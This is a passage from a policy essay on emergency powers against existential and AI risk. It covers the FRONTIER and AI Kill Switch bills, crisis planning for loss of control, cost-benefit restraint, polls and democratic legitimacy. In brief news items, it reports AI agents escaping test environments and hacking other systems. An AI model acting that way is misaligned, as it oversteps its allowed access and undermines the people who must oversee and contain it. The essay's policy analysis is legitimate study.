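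- A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, so officials could stop a model for about four and a half months before they needed a fresh finding of danger.
- The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.
- Congress would receive every order.
- No other federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

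The last limit responds to June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a rival bill, points out that the department used an export-control directive, a trade instrument not designed for AI emergencies. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu writes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would have had to use the new process if its reason was catastrophic risk. But an official could avoid this process by citing another reason, such as the danger of foreign access.

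The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is low by the field's standards. The bill covers foreseeable incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, if the model makes a material contribution in one of the ways the bill lists. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion of damage without threatening civilization. A low threshold lets officials act before a problem grows, but it also means they could use the power many times without facing an existential risk.

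The greater concern in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute for AI Policy, is that the power would go unused. Only about five companies would have outside auditors with a duty to alert the Secretary to an imminent danger. The bill gives officials no funding and no power to investigate incidents. The new under secretary who would run the system would not need Senate confirmation.

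Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies that defied a shutdown order would face fines of up to $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). The announcement promises a graduated response but mentions no time limit, hearing or court review. The bill would also give the power to a security department, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives it to one that mostly deals with business.

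The campaign group ControlAI supports the Kill Switch Act and backed a similar British proposal. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with the support of 11 MPs, proposed an amendment that would let ministers turn off AI systems or data centers that posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life, as TechRound reported. The government later refused a kill switch. ControlAI has also drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain, whether or not there was an emergency, and give officials powers of monitoring and control.

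### How the requests score

The test asks whether a measure bypasses ordinary legislation or courts, suspends rights, uses force, or depends on secrecy.

| Document | Main request | Legal route | Result on the four-part test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes and Kemp, 2024 | Early-warning treaties and a stronger UN | Treaties and the UN | No extraordinary features |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2025 | Better governance of five risks | International law and institutions | No extraordinary features |
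| Eleven-group letter, 2024 | Passage of AI bills already through committee | Congress | No extraordinary features |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2024 | Reports of AI incidents | British regulation | No extraordinary features |
| Future of Life Institute, undated | Licenses and audits for advanced AI | Legislation | No extraordinary features |
| The Future Society, undated | Crisis plans and checks on AI chips | Work with officials and allied governments | No extraordinary features |
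| Global Shield, 2025 | Renewal of the Defense Production Act, with a registry | Act of Congress with an expiry date | Partly bypasses the legislature |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2025 | Power to direct AI companies in a crisis | Act of Parliament | Partly bypasses the legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Audits, incident reports and temporary shutdown orders | Act of Congress | Partly bypasses the legislature; courts can review orders |
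| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Shutdown orders from Homeland Security | Act of Congress | Partly bypasses the legislature |
| Sobel amendment, 2026 | Shutdown of AI systems and data centers by ministers | Act of Parliament | Partly bypasses the legislature |
| ControlAI's draft bill, undated | Ban on superintelligence | Act of Parliament | Restricts some research; effect on privacy depends on the monitoring |

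Six of the twelve documents have none of the four features. Five partly bypass the legislature, because once it had granted the power, officials could act in a crisis without a new vote. ControlAI's ban would pass through Parliament in the normal way but would limit what researchers may do. None of the twelve has military force or secret action as its main request.

These numbers depend heavily on which documents were selected. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, which includes strikes on data centers, would have added a much harsher entry, and a dozen papers on pandemics would probably have added many mild ones. The scores also cover only the main requests, so counting a minor clause in one of the bills could change its score.

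At least some of the field's requests have become more forceful as AI systems have become more capable, and this pattern is harder to attribute to the selection. Four of the five requests for emergency powers concern AI, and all four date from September 2025 or later. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience moved from asking for incident reports to asking for emergency powers within about a year.

### Planning for an AI crisis

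A shutdown power is not much use if nobody knows who should exercise it or whether it would work. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), from an AI governance research group run by the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, examines what governments would need to be able to do in an AI crisis.

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this approach works badly for AI, because experts disagree enormously about what will happen and when. The approach has also failed for better-understood dangers. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

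Their alternative starts with many scenarios instead of the likeliest one. The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, the researchers vary features such as whether anybody intended the harm. They then take an ability a government might need, such as shutting down a model that is already in use, and ask a series of questions about it in each scenario:

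1. Would it help at all?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
3. Could something else do the same job?
4. How effective would it be?
5. How much harm would it do to other people?

Finally, they compare the results under several rules for choosing. One favors abilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another favors those that matter in the worst cases.

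The pilot covered 13 of the 65 abilities on the team's list, and at most two members rated each one, so the results are tentative. Getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. All but one of the 13 would need preparation. A loss of control could require up to 12 of them at once, so a government that had prepared only some of them might still fail.

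The researchers found that governments would need only one group of abilities for existential scenarios beyond those needed for lesser global catastrophes, namely the abilities to contain chips, models, systems in use and infrastructure. These are mostly coercive. If the pattern holds up, a government preparing for a broad range of crises would begin by deciding who is in charge and whom to call, while one concentrating on extinction would put more effort into powers to shut things down. Both approaches might be needed, but the first has fewer drawbacks if the danger never arrives.

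Including power concentration in the method is useful because it makes planners consider people who misuse AI with full legal authority. But governments are unlikely to plan thoroughly for their own abuses, so someone outside government would have to do that work.

Other proposals focus on the sequence of a response. Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a government agency would coordinate emergency containment and then get access to information to investigate the cause. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, adds milder recommendations, such as better protection for AI models and a stronger safety culture in companies. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post by a humanitarian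 worker, raises the question of who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, a job nobody has at present.

China has gone further than most governments in writing such plans. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025. Britain's plans are less developed. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MP asked how the government was preparing for a loss of control over AI, and a minister replied in March 2026 that many experts take the possibility seriously and that the AI Security Institute was researching it.

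### What governments have adopted

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense bill, comes closest to the field's general program. The act, codified in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is narrower than Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which also include an inescapable tyranny.

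The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress every ten years on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies, and to estimate the risk over the next 30 years. The department must also add to its emergency plans a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, including ways to increase the supply of necessities such as food. Some researchers in the field study how people could grow enough food if smoke or ash blocked the sun. The strategy must also describe the legal powers that the government would use, but the act creates no emergency powers and has none of the four features of an extraordinary measure.

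Implementation has been slow. The first report, based on a RAND study, was due in December 2023, but the department published it about ten months late, in autumn 2024, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). A ten-year reporting cycle also suits supervolcanoes much better than AI. The OECD's *Country case study* finds that American management of emerging risks is fragmented and that Homeland Security lacks a consistent way to ensure its own recommendations lead to action.

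American states have acted on AI while Congress has not. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) explains that California requires the most advanced developers to disclose safety information and report incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Illinois has passed a similar law, and New York's will take effect in January 2027. The laws' sponsors use alarming language, describing AI agents that hacked companies as a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But the laws rely on publicity and reports, much as Methmann and Rothe found with climate change.

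The full House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act or the Kill Switch Act by mid-September 2026. Committees had approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, which is one reason some safety groups have reservations about it.

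The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. One lets the government get up to 30 days of early access to new models, Scribner reports. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

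The accord covers some of the same ground as the audits in the FRONTIER Act, but it is voluntary and carries no fines. It is not an extraordinary measure, since it compels nobody. Companies can abandon voluntary commitments when these become expensive, a weakness that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience saw in Britain.

The European Union has the strongest powers of any government discussed here except China's. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

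Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover such tests.

These powers could affect a company more than a 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act, because the Commission can impose restrictions without finding that an emergency exists, and those restrictions can last longer than a few months. The powers are still ordinary by the working test, because the European Parliament and the member states approved them after years of public argument, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. A government can therefore control dangerous technology quite strictly without emergency politics if it starts early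 enough.

### Do the requests understate what advocates want?

A skeptic can object that organizations ask in public only for what they think legislators will accept, and there is some evidence for this. When ControlAI endorsed the Kill Switch Act, its American director, Connor Leahy, called it "a great step in the right direction" but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. In June 2026 a safety group complained that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, compared the situation to a "four-alarm fire" and called the bill only a first step, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay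 Obernolte, 2026).

But ControlAI has published the ban it ultimately wants, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published its draft treaty, including its provision for strikes, so anyone who reads more than one document can see their larger aims. Asking for a small step while openly seeking a bigger one is normal in politics, and legislators can accept the first and refuse the second. The objection is stronger against organizations that have published only modest requests, because outsiders cannot check what their members would support in a crisis.

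Critics also worry about how other people will use the warnings. Organizations sometimes encourage such uses by adapting their language to the audience. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited risks to society and humanity. In supporting the Kill Switch Act, the institute's head of AI and national security, Hamza Chaudhry, called shutdown powers "a national security necessity" for guaranteeing American leadership in AI. That language may win votes, but it also appeals to officials who care more about beating China than about preventing extinction, and who would hold the power if Congress granted it.

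The harshest American measure against an AI model so far is the Commerce Department's order of June 2026. Officials needed none of the twelve documents to issue it, because they used an existing export-control law. Refusing every request for emergency powers would therefore not prevent emergency measures. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates, hearings and reports to Congress would limit officials whatever the bill's supporters privately hope for, but only if courts enforce them and officials cannot switch to another law.

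## Are democratic legitimacy and restraint built into the field's recommendations?

Legislators wrote the expiry dates and court hearings into the FRONTIER Act. Defenders of the existential-risk field say its own principles would rule out most extraordinary measures anyway, and they can cite some of the authors whom critics accuse of inviting emergency politics.

### Ord's warnings

Near the end of *The Precipice*, Ord advises people who want to protect humanity's future not to take irreversible actions unilaterally, because of the unilateralist's curse. He also tells them not to push for ill-considered regulation, exaggerate the risks or become fanatical. He observes that people feel free to do whatever it takes when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to act. He tells readers never to give in to that temptation, because one person without integrity could stain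 the whole cause.

In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord said that governments cannot learn to prevent existential catastrophes by trial and error, because humanity could not recover from the first failure. But he warned that if governments become convinced they must never fail, they may "protectively overreach" and diminish humanity's potential without noticing, and he did not say who would stop them.

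Nobody has to follow Ord's advice. Two years after his book appeared, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest donors to work on existential risk, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding his customers. The jury did not have to decide whether he thought the cause excused the fraud, and leading effective altruists condemned him. But the fraud happened even though many people around him endorsed rules like Ord's.

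Advice to AI developers has the same weakness. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, warns them against imposing significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He also wants people with no conflict of interest to take part in the decisions. If a company adopted these rules voluntarily, its own managers would still decide whether the evidence was overwhelming.

### A long reflection before irreversible choices

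Ord wants humanity to reach existential security first, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. People would then have time for what he calls the Long Reflection, which might last centuries. During it, they would decide whether to settle other planets, how far to alter human bodies and minds, and whether everyone should share one kind of future. He described it to Fitch as a public conversation that anyone could join.

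Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, argues that Ord's view is much less demanding than Bostrom's early one, which insisted on technological maturity. On Belfield's reading of Ord, people could decide after the Long Reflection never to leave Earth or enhance themselves, and that would be one legitimate way to use their potential.

Cremer and Kemp object that people need some idea of humanity's potential before they can say what threatens it. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree about which societies are dystopias. They also disagreed bitterly about how much freedom to give up for safety during the Covid-19 pandemic, a much smaller danger. Ord writes that if "we" steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are.

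The Long Reflection would also come too late to safeguard the hardest choices about surveillance, bans and force, because governments would make them earlier, on the way to existential security. The reflection would need enforcement too. Belfield says its supporters want no substantial space settlement or enhancement until it is over, so for centuries somebody would have to stop the people who refused to wait. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post that takes up Ord's idea, calls the choice at stake the most important that humanity will ever make. A choice that important would give every government a strong motive to control the public conversation.

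### Why permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known case for worrying about lasting tyranny in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that totalitarian regimes had been unstable for two main reasons. New leaders sometimes lost faith in the system, as Mikhail Gorbachev did, and people could see that life was better in freer countries. Technology might remove the first weakness, for example by letting rulers live much longer or screen their successors for loyalty. A world government would remove the second, because people would have no freer country to compare it with.

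Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall and 25 percent if it fell to one. Nathan and Hyams cite Caplan's chapter as a contrast to Bostrom's argument for surveillance and world government.

If such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, then on Caplan's figures a single world government would have to cut the other existential risks by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. Ord's total for this century is about 17 points, so even a government that removed all of that risk would fall short unless the danger stayed high in later centuries. These figures are personal guesses, but someone who accepts the field's way of weighing risks could use them to reject world government without appealing to rights.

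Ord similarly warns that a world government with a single point of control could increase existential risk overall, and he calls a world under permanent totalitarian rule a "world in chains". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (Balwit, 2021) gives the example of a regime whose surveillance is so effective that nobody can ever break free.

This reasoning gives no comparable protection against ordinary abuses. A government that jailed a thousand scientists for ten years would do them a grave wrong, but in a calculation that covers 10¹⁶ future lives, that wrong would count for almost nothing unless the regime became permanent. Concern about dystopias has also produced little policy. *Thoughts on Toby Ord’s policy & research recommendations*, a largely favorable forum post, notes that none of the proposals listed at the end of *The Precipice* is aimed specifically at them.

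Belfield has a more practical objection to mass surveillance. States and large companies have created most existential risks so far, and Belfield expects them to create most of the risk from new biotechnology and AI too. Watching eight billion individuals would then be an inefficient way to reduce risk. But this objection depends on an estimate of who is dangerous, which could change if a lethal pathogen became easy to make at home. Belfield answers Bostrom's easy-nukes scenario with standard replies to moral dilemmas, such as disputing the scenario or noting that other moral views face the same problem, but neither of these rules out the surveillance.

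### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

The most detailed proposal for restraint is in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, by Shulman and Thornley, who take the long-term future very seriously. They argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the astronomical-stakes argument because it would justify too much. A government that accepted it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It might raise taxes and cut Social Security to pay for these measures, and voters would soon remove it from office.

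Shulman and Thornley recommend the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. It relies on the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If people will pay $700 on average to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

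Their proposed program includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people out of a world population of nine billion.

| Step | Cautious assumptions | Less cautious assumptions |
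|---|---|---|
| Cut in the ten-year risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death (five-ninths of that) | about 0.055 points | about 0.28 points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Value before discounting | $1.27 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
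| Value after discounting for ten years | $646 billion (at 7 percent a year) | $8.05 trillion (at 3 percent a year) |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

Americans already alive would gain about 80 percent of the years of life saved, so the program passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight. A risk reduction of only 0.06 percentage points would be enough for the program to break even.

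The weakest estimate is how much the program would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one and agree that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That reduction is small relative to their estimate of the ten-year risk, about 1.85 percent, which they derive from Ord's figures for AI and pandemics and his estimate for nuclear war. But if the true risk were below 0.06 percent, even eliminating it would not justify the program's price.

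Longtermists could still try to persuade citizens to pay for more. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of distant generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilization. But Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not lobby, even in private, for anything beyond what citizens will pay for. They compare the bargain to the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue the hitchhiker only in return for payment in town, but once they arrive the hitchhiker has no selfish reason to pay. Voters face a similar risk, because people who promise restraint may abandon it once they have power.

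Shulman and Thornley suggest writing the rule into executive orders, regulations and statutes. A later president can revoke an executive order, so a statute would protect voters better. Until a legislature passes one, keeping the pledge is up to the people who make it.

### What happens when the estimated stakes rise?

Cost-benefit analysis limits the influence of astronomical numbers of future lives, because it counts only lives that existing people will pay to protect. But anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely can still use it to justify very expensive measures. On the cautious assumptions, a measure that cut the ten-year risk by 10 percentage points would be worth about $65 trillion, roughly twice what the American economy produces in a year.

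The method doesn't exclude Bostrom's surveillance system either. At his price of $140 a person a year, covering the American population would cost about $460 billion over ten years. If other countries paid for their own people, the system would pass the test for Americans if it cut the risk by a little over 0.07 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley could answer that the loss of privacy is a cost too. If each American would pay $1,000 a year to remain unwatched, the system would have to cut the risk by nearly 0.6 points. But a frightened official could still conclude that the benefits exceed the costs, and then only a constraint outside the calculation, such as a constitutional right, would prevent the surveillance.

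Democratic acceptability also changes over time. Shulman and Thornley call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it, and that depends on how frightened voters are. After the September 11 attacks, the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1.

Judging measures one at a time can also lead a government to approve too many. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost, because spending on one leaves less for the others. The program that Shulman and Thornley propose, at $40 billion a year, is too small for this to matter much. It would matter if a government considered a long halt to AI development, a surveillance network and a system of refuges, and approved each because its own benefits exceeded its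 costs.

### Cremer and Kemp's democratic remedies

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary people to take part in the decisions, whereas cost-benefit analysis leaves them to officials who estimate what people would pay. They understand democracy as deliberation followed by a vote, among a varied public whose members have equal power. They propose more surveys, citizens' assemblies on which risks to accept, and a field that recruits from many more countries, classes and disciplines. Policies meant to reduce existential risk would go through such assemblies and then need wider public approval.

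They give three reasons. Human survival concerns everybody, so anyone who would exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. Varied groups make better judgments than small groups of experts. And voters can block dangerous ideas, because they are unlikely to accept measures that might kill many of them.

The claim about judgment draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically and in computer simulations that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. Their model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer. This assumption fits a question such as how fast a virus would spread, but fits less well when people disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety.

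The evidence that voters prevent disasters is mixed. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies avoid famines and are less likely to go to war, and they cite surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons. But in a 2015 survey of Americans by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60 percent said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it ended a war and saved 20,000 American soldiers. Voters may protect themselves much more reliably than they protect foreigners, who would suffer most from a strike on another country's data center.

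Assemblies can also lack power. In 2019 a lottery picked 150 French citizens to propose climate policies, and President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The government dropped or weakened many of them, including one to create a crime of ecocide. Assemblies would also be too slow once an emergency had begun, as the French one met for about nine months. They would be more useful beforehand, when members could debate which events should trigger emergency powers and which measures should stay forbidden.

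Ord raises a different democratic concern, that most people affected by today's decisions are too young to vote or have not been born. He suggested to Fitch that legislatures such as the US Senate might reserve seats for representatives of future generations. He wanted some way to hold these representatives to account, but their constituents could not vote them out. Whoever appointed them would therefore have considerable power over what future generations supposedly wanted.

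### Did AI safety keep the public out?

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that work on AI safety had traditionally "excluded the public by design". Researchers, executives and policymakers communicated through long technical posts and closed meetings because they feared that publicity might start a race to build superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's bestseller on the subject helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. Around 2024, 17 prominent experts surveyed about the community's mistakes complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. One of them, Richard Ngo, observed that outsiders find it hard to trust the stated motives of people whose actions look the same as deliberate power-seeking.

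Some of Nathan and Hyams's interviews show how insiders exert influence. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention. Together they changed a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on ethics. The interviewee said the member neither cared about nor understood the issue. Another interviewee avoided the phrase "global catastrophic risk" because it scared senior leaders, and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". Such influence is close to the opposite of a securitizing move because it creates no emergency, but it also leaves voters with little idea of what has happened or why.

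People in the field have conceded part of the criticism. In a comment on Belfield's post, a co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote that plans for the long-term future made by people of one background would lack legitimacy when carried out. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, goes much further and accuses effective altruism of organizing whole areas of public life undemocratically and diverting money from movements for social change.

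Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He told Transformer that insiders know far more than everyone else, and he fears that a movement that took up every complaint about AI would lose sight of extinction. For example, crowds might rally behind data center moratoriums that did little for safety. He thinks the field's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both.

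Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organized groups will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs an AI risk campaign group, wants to start from worries about children, jobs and data centers. His own career shows one danger that cautious insiders fear. The Center for AI Safety dropped him as its director of public engagement after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words. But a movement can also restrain angry people, as PauseAI argued after the attack on Altman's home.

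Leicht is probably right that a mass movement would water down the message, but this is partly good for legitimacy. If the people who join care more about their jobs than about superintelligence, policy should reflect that unless someone persuades them otherwise.

### What polls find

Polls show broad support for caution. In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause, YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and asked whether they would support such a pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69 percent said yes. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and found 51 percent in favor of a pause and 25 percent against. The gap between two polls in the same month suggests that results depend heavily on wording and sampling.

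In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults, 80 percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. The 64 percent that campaigners cite combines people who wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable with people who wanted none ever. That is a majority against going ahead now, but not for any single law.

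People who support caution may not be thinking about extinction. Transformer reports that in a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Opinions about extinction also change easily. Shulman and Thornley cite an experiment in which 23 percent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. These shifts are a reason to let people deliberate before counting their answers.

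None of the polls about AI asked whether people would accept a ban on publishing some research, a register of former AI scientists or airstrikes on foreign data centers, so favoring "a pause" does not amount to approving any of these measures.

### Majority support and democratic control

A majority can also support a grave wrong. In March 1942 the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans whether the government was right to move Japanese noncitizens away from the Pacific coast, and 93 percent said yes. Fifty-nine percent also wanted to move American citizens of Japanese descent. The government detained about 120,000 people, most of them citizens. In 1988 Congress apologized and paid compensation to the survivors.

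Democratic control requires that people can find out what officials are doing, change the terms of a measure and end it. A poll taken at the start provides none of this. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for strong public buy-in before governments lift its ban, and a favorable poll might satisfy that wording without giving anybody a say in how inspectors enforced the ban while it was in force. The reports to Congress and court challenges under the FRONTIER Act would be a form of democratic control even if few voters had heard of the bill.

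## Should existential risk be taken out of security politics, or given a cooperative kind of security?

Reports to Congress and court hearings restrain officials who already hold emergency powers. Scholars of securitization debate the earlier question of whether governments should treat existential risk as a security matter at all. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, thought they should, as long as they tried to protect humankind and not only their own states. Some of his critics doubt that security policy can work that way. Other scholars would reduce the danger through disaster planning, public health and ordinary regulation, without declaring an emergency.

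### A security policy for humankind

National security policy protects a state. Human security, which the United Nations Development Programme promoted in 1994, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger, disease and violence. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued that neither suits dangers that could destroy civilization or kill everyone, and proposed a framework that protects humankind. The table compares this framework with the usual meanings of national and human security.

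| | National security | Human security | Existential security (Sears) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | Individual people | Humankind |
| Core value | Sovereignty and territory | Safety, basic needs and dignity | Survival of humanity |
| Main threats | Hostile states and armed groups | Poverty, disease, violence and repression | Dangers that people create and that could cause collapse or extinction |
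| Means | Armed force, deterrence and alliances | Development, aid and the protection of rights | Mutual restraint and resilience |
| Actors | National governments | Governments, international bodies and aid groups | States and global political institutions |
| Time span | Mostly years or decades | Mostly the present | Many generations |

Mutual restraint means that governments limit their own dangerous capabilities on condition that others do the same. Resilience means that a society can absorb a disaster and recover. Neither requires an enemy. The framework covers only dangers that people create, so it excludes asteroid impacts.

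Sears warned that treating these dangers as national-security problems could make them worse. A government that fears a rival's nuclear weapons often builds its own, so two arsenals threaten humanity instead of one. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he argued that military force and the balance of power are no longer suited to the weapons states possess. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, cites a wargame in which teams played an American-Chinese conflict over Taiwan 15 times. Three of the games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. A wargame can't measure how likely such a war is, but it shows how players defending national interests can end up in one.

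Sears finished a dissertation on why states so rarely act for humanity as a whole soon before he died in March 2023. According to the summary in *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on a forum for effective altruists, he thought whether they did so depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or competed. When leaders see a rival as the danger, rather than the technology itself, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

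His earliest case was atomic energy. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. But the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

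Sears also studied the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Belfield's tribute, *Nathan Sears* (2023), questions whether that treaty was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history. As an example of great-power cooperation, Belfield prefers the superpowers' treaty limiting missile defenses, which lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

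That treaty was not an extraordinary measure under the working test, because the US Senate approved it through its normal process, by 88 votes to 2. Sears followed the Copenhagen School in calling the action he wanted from states extraordinary, but the mutual restraint at the center of his framework has mostly come through ordinary diplomacy.

### Sears's meaning and Ord's

Ord uses "existential security" to mean a condition of the world in which existential risk stays low, while Sears uses it to mean a kind of security policy. A government could follow Sears's policy for decades without reaching Ord's goal, and better technology might bring the world closer to that goal without any security policy.

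Ord's goal is also much more demanding. If mutual restraint cut existential risk from one in six per century to one in a hundred, that would be a major success for any security policy, but humanity would still have only an even chance of lasting another 6,900 years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require an average risk below about one in 14,000 per century.

The two meanings of existential security also differ over tyranny. Ord would count a regime that ended war by permanently subjugating everyone as an existential catastrophe. Sears's definition does not exclude such a regime, because it makes survival the core value and defines the threats as collapse and extinction. He preferred restraint among several independent states, which would make such a regime less likely, but someone who pursued his goal by other means could lose that protection.

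Later writers sometimes combine the two meanings. Lewis-Jones presents existential security both as a framework and as a condition of high security that probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons.

### Who speaks for humanity?

After Sears's death, *Global Policy*, the journal that had published his article, ran several responses to his work. Tom Hobson, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote one of them with Olaf Corry, the scholar who distinguished threats from risks.

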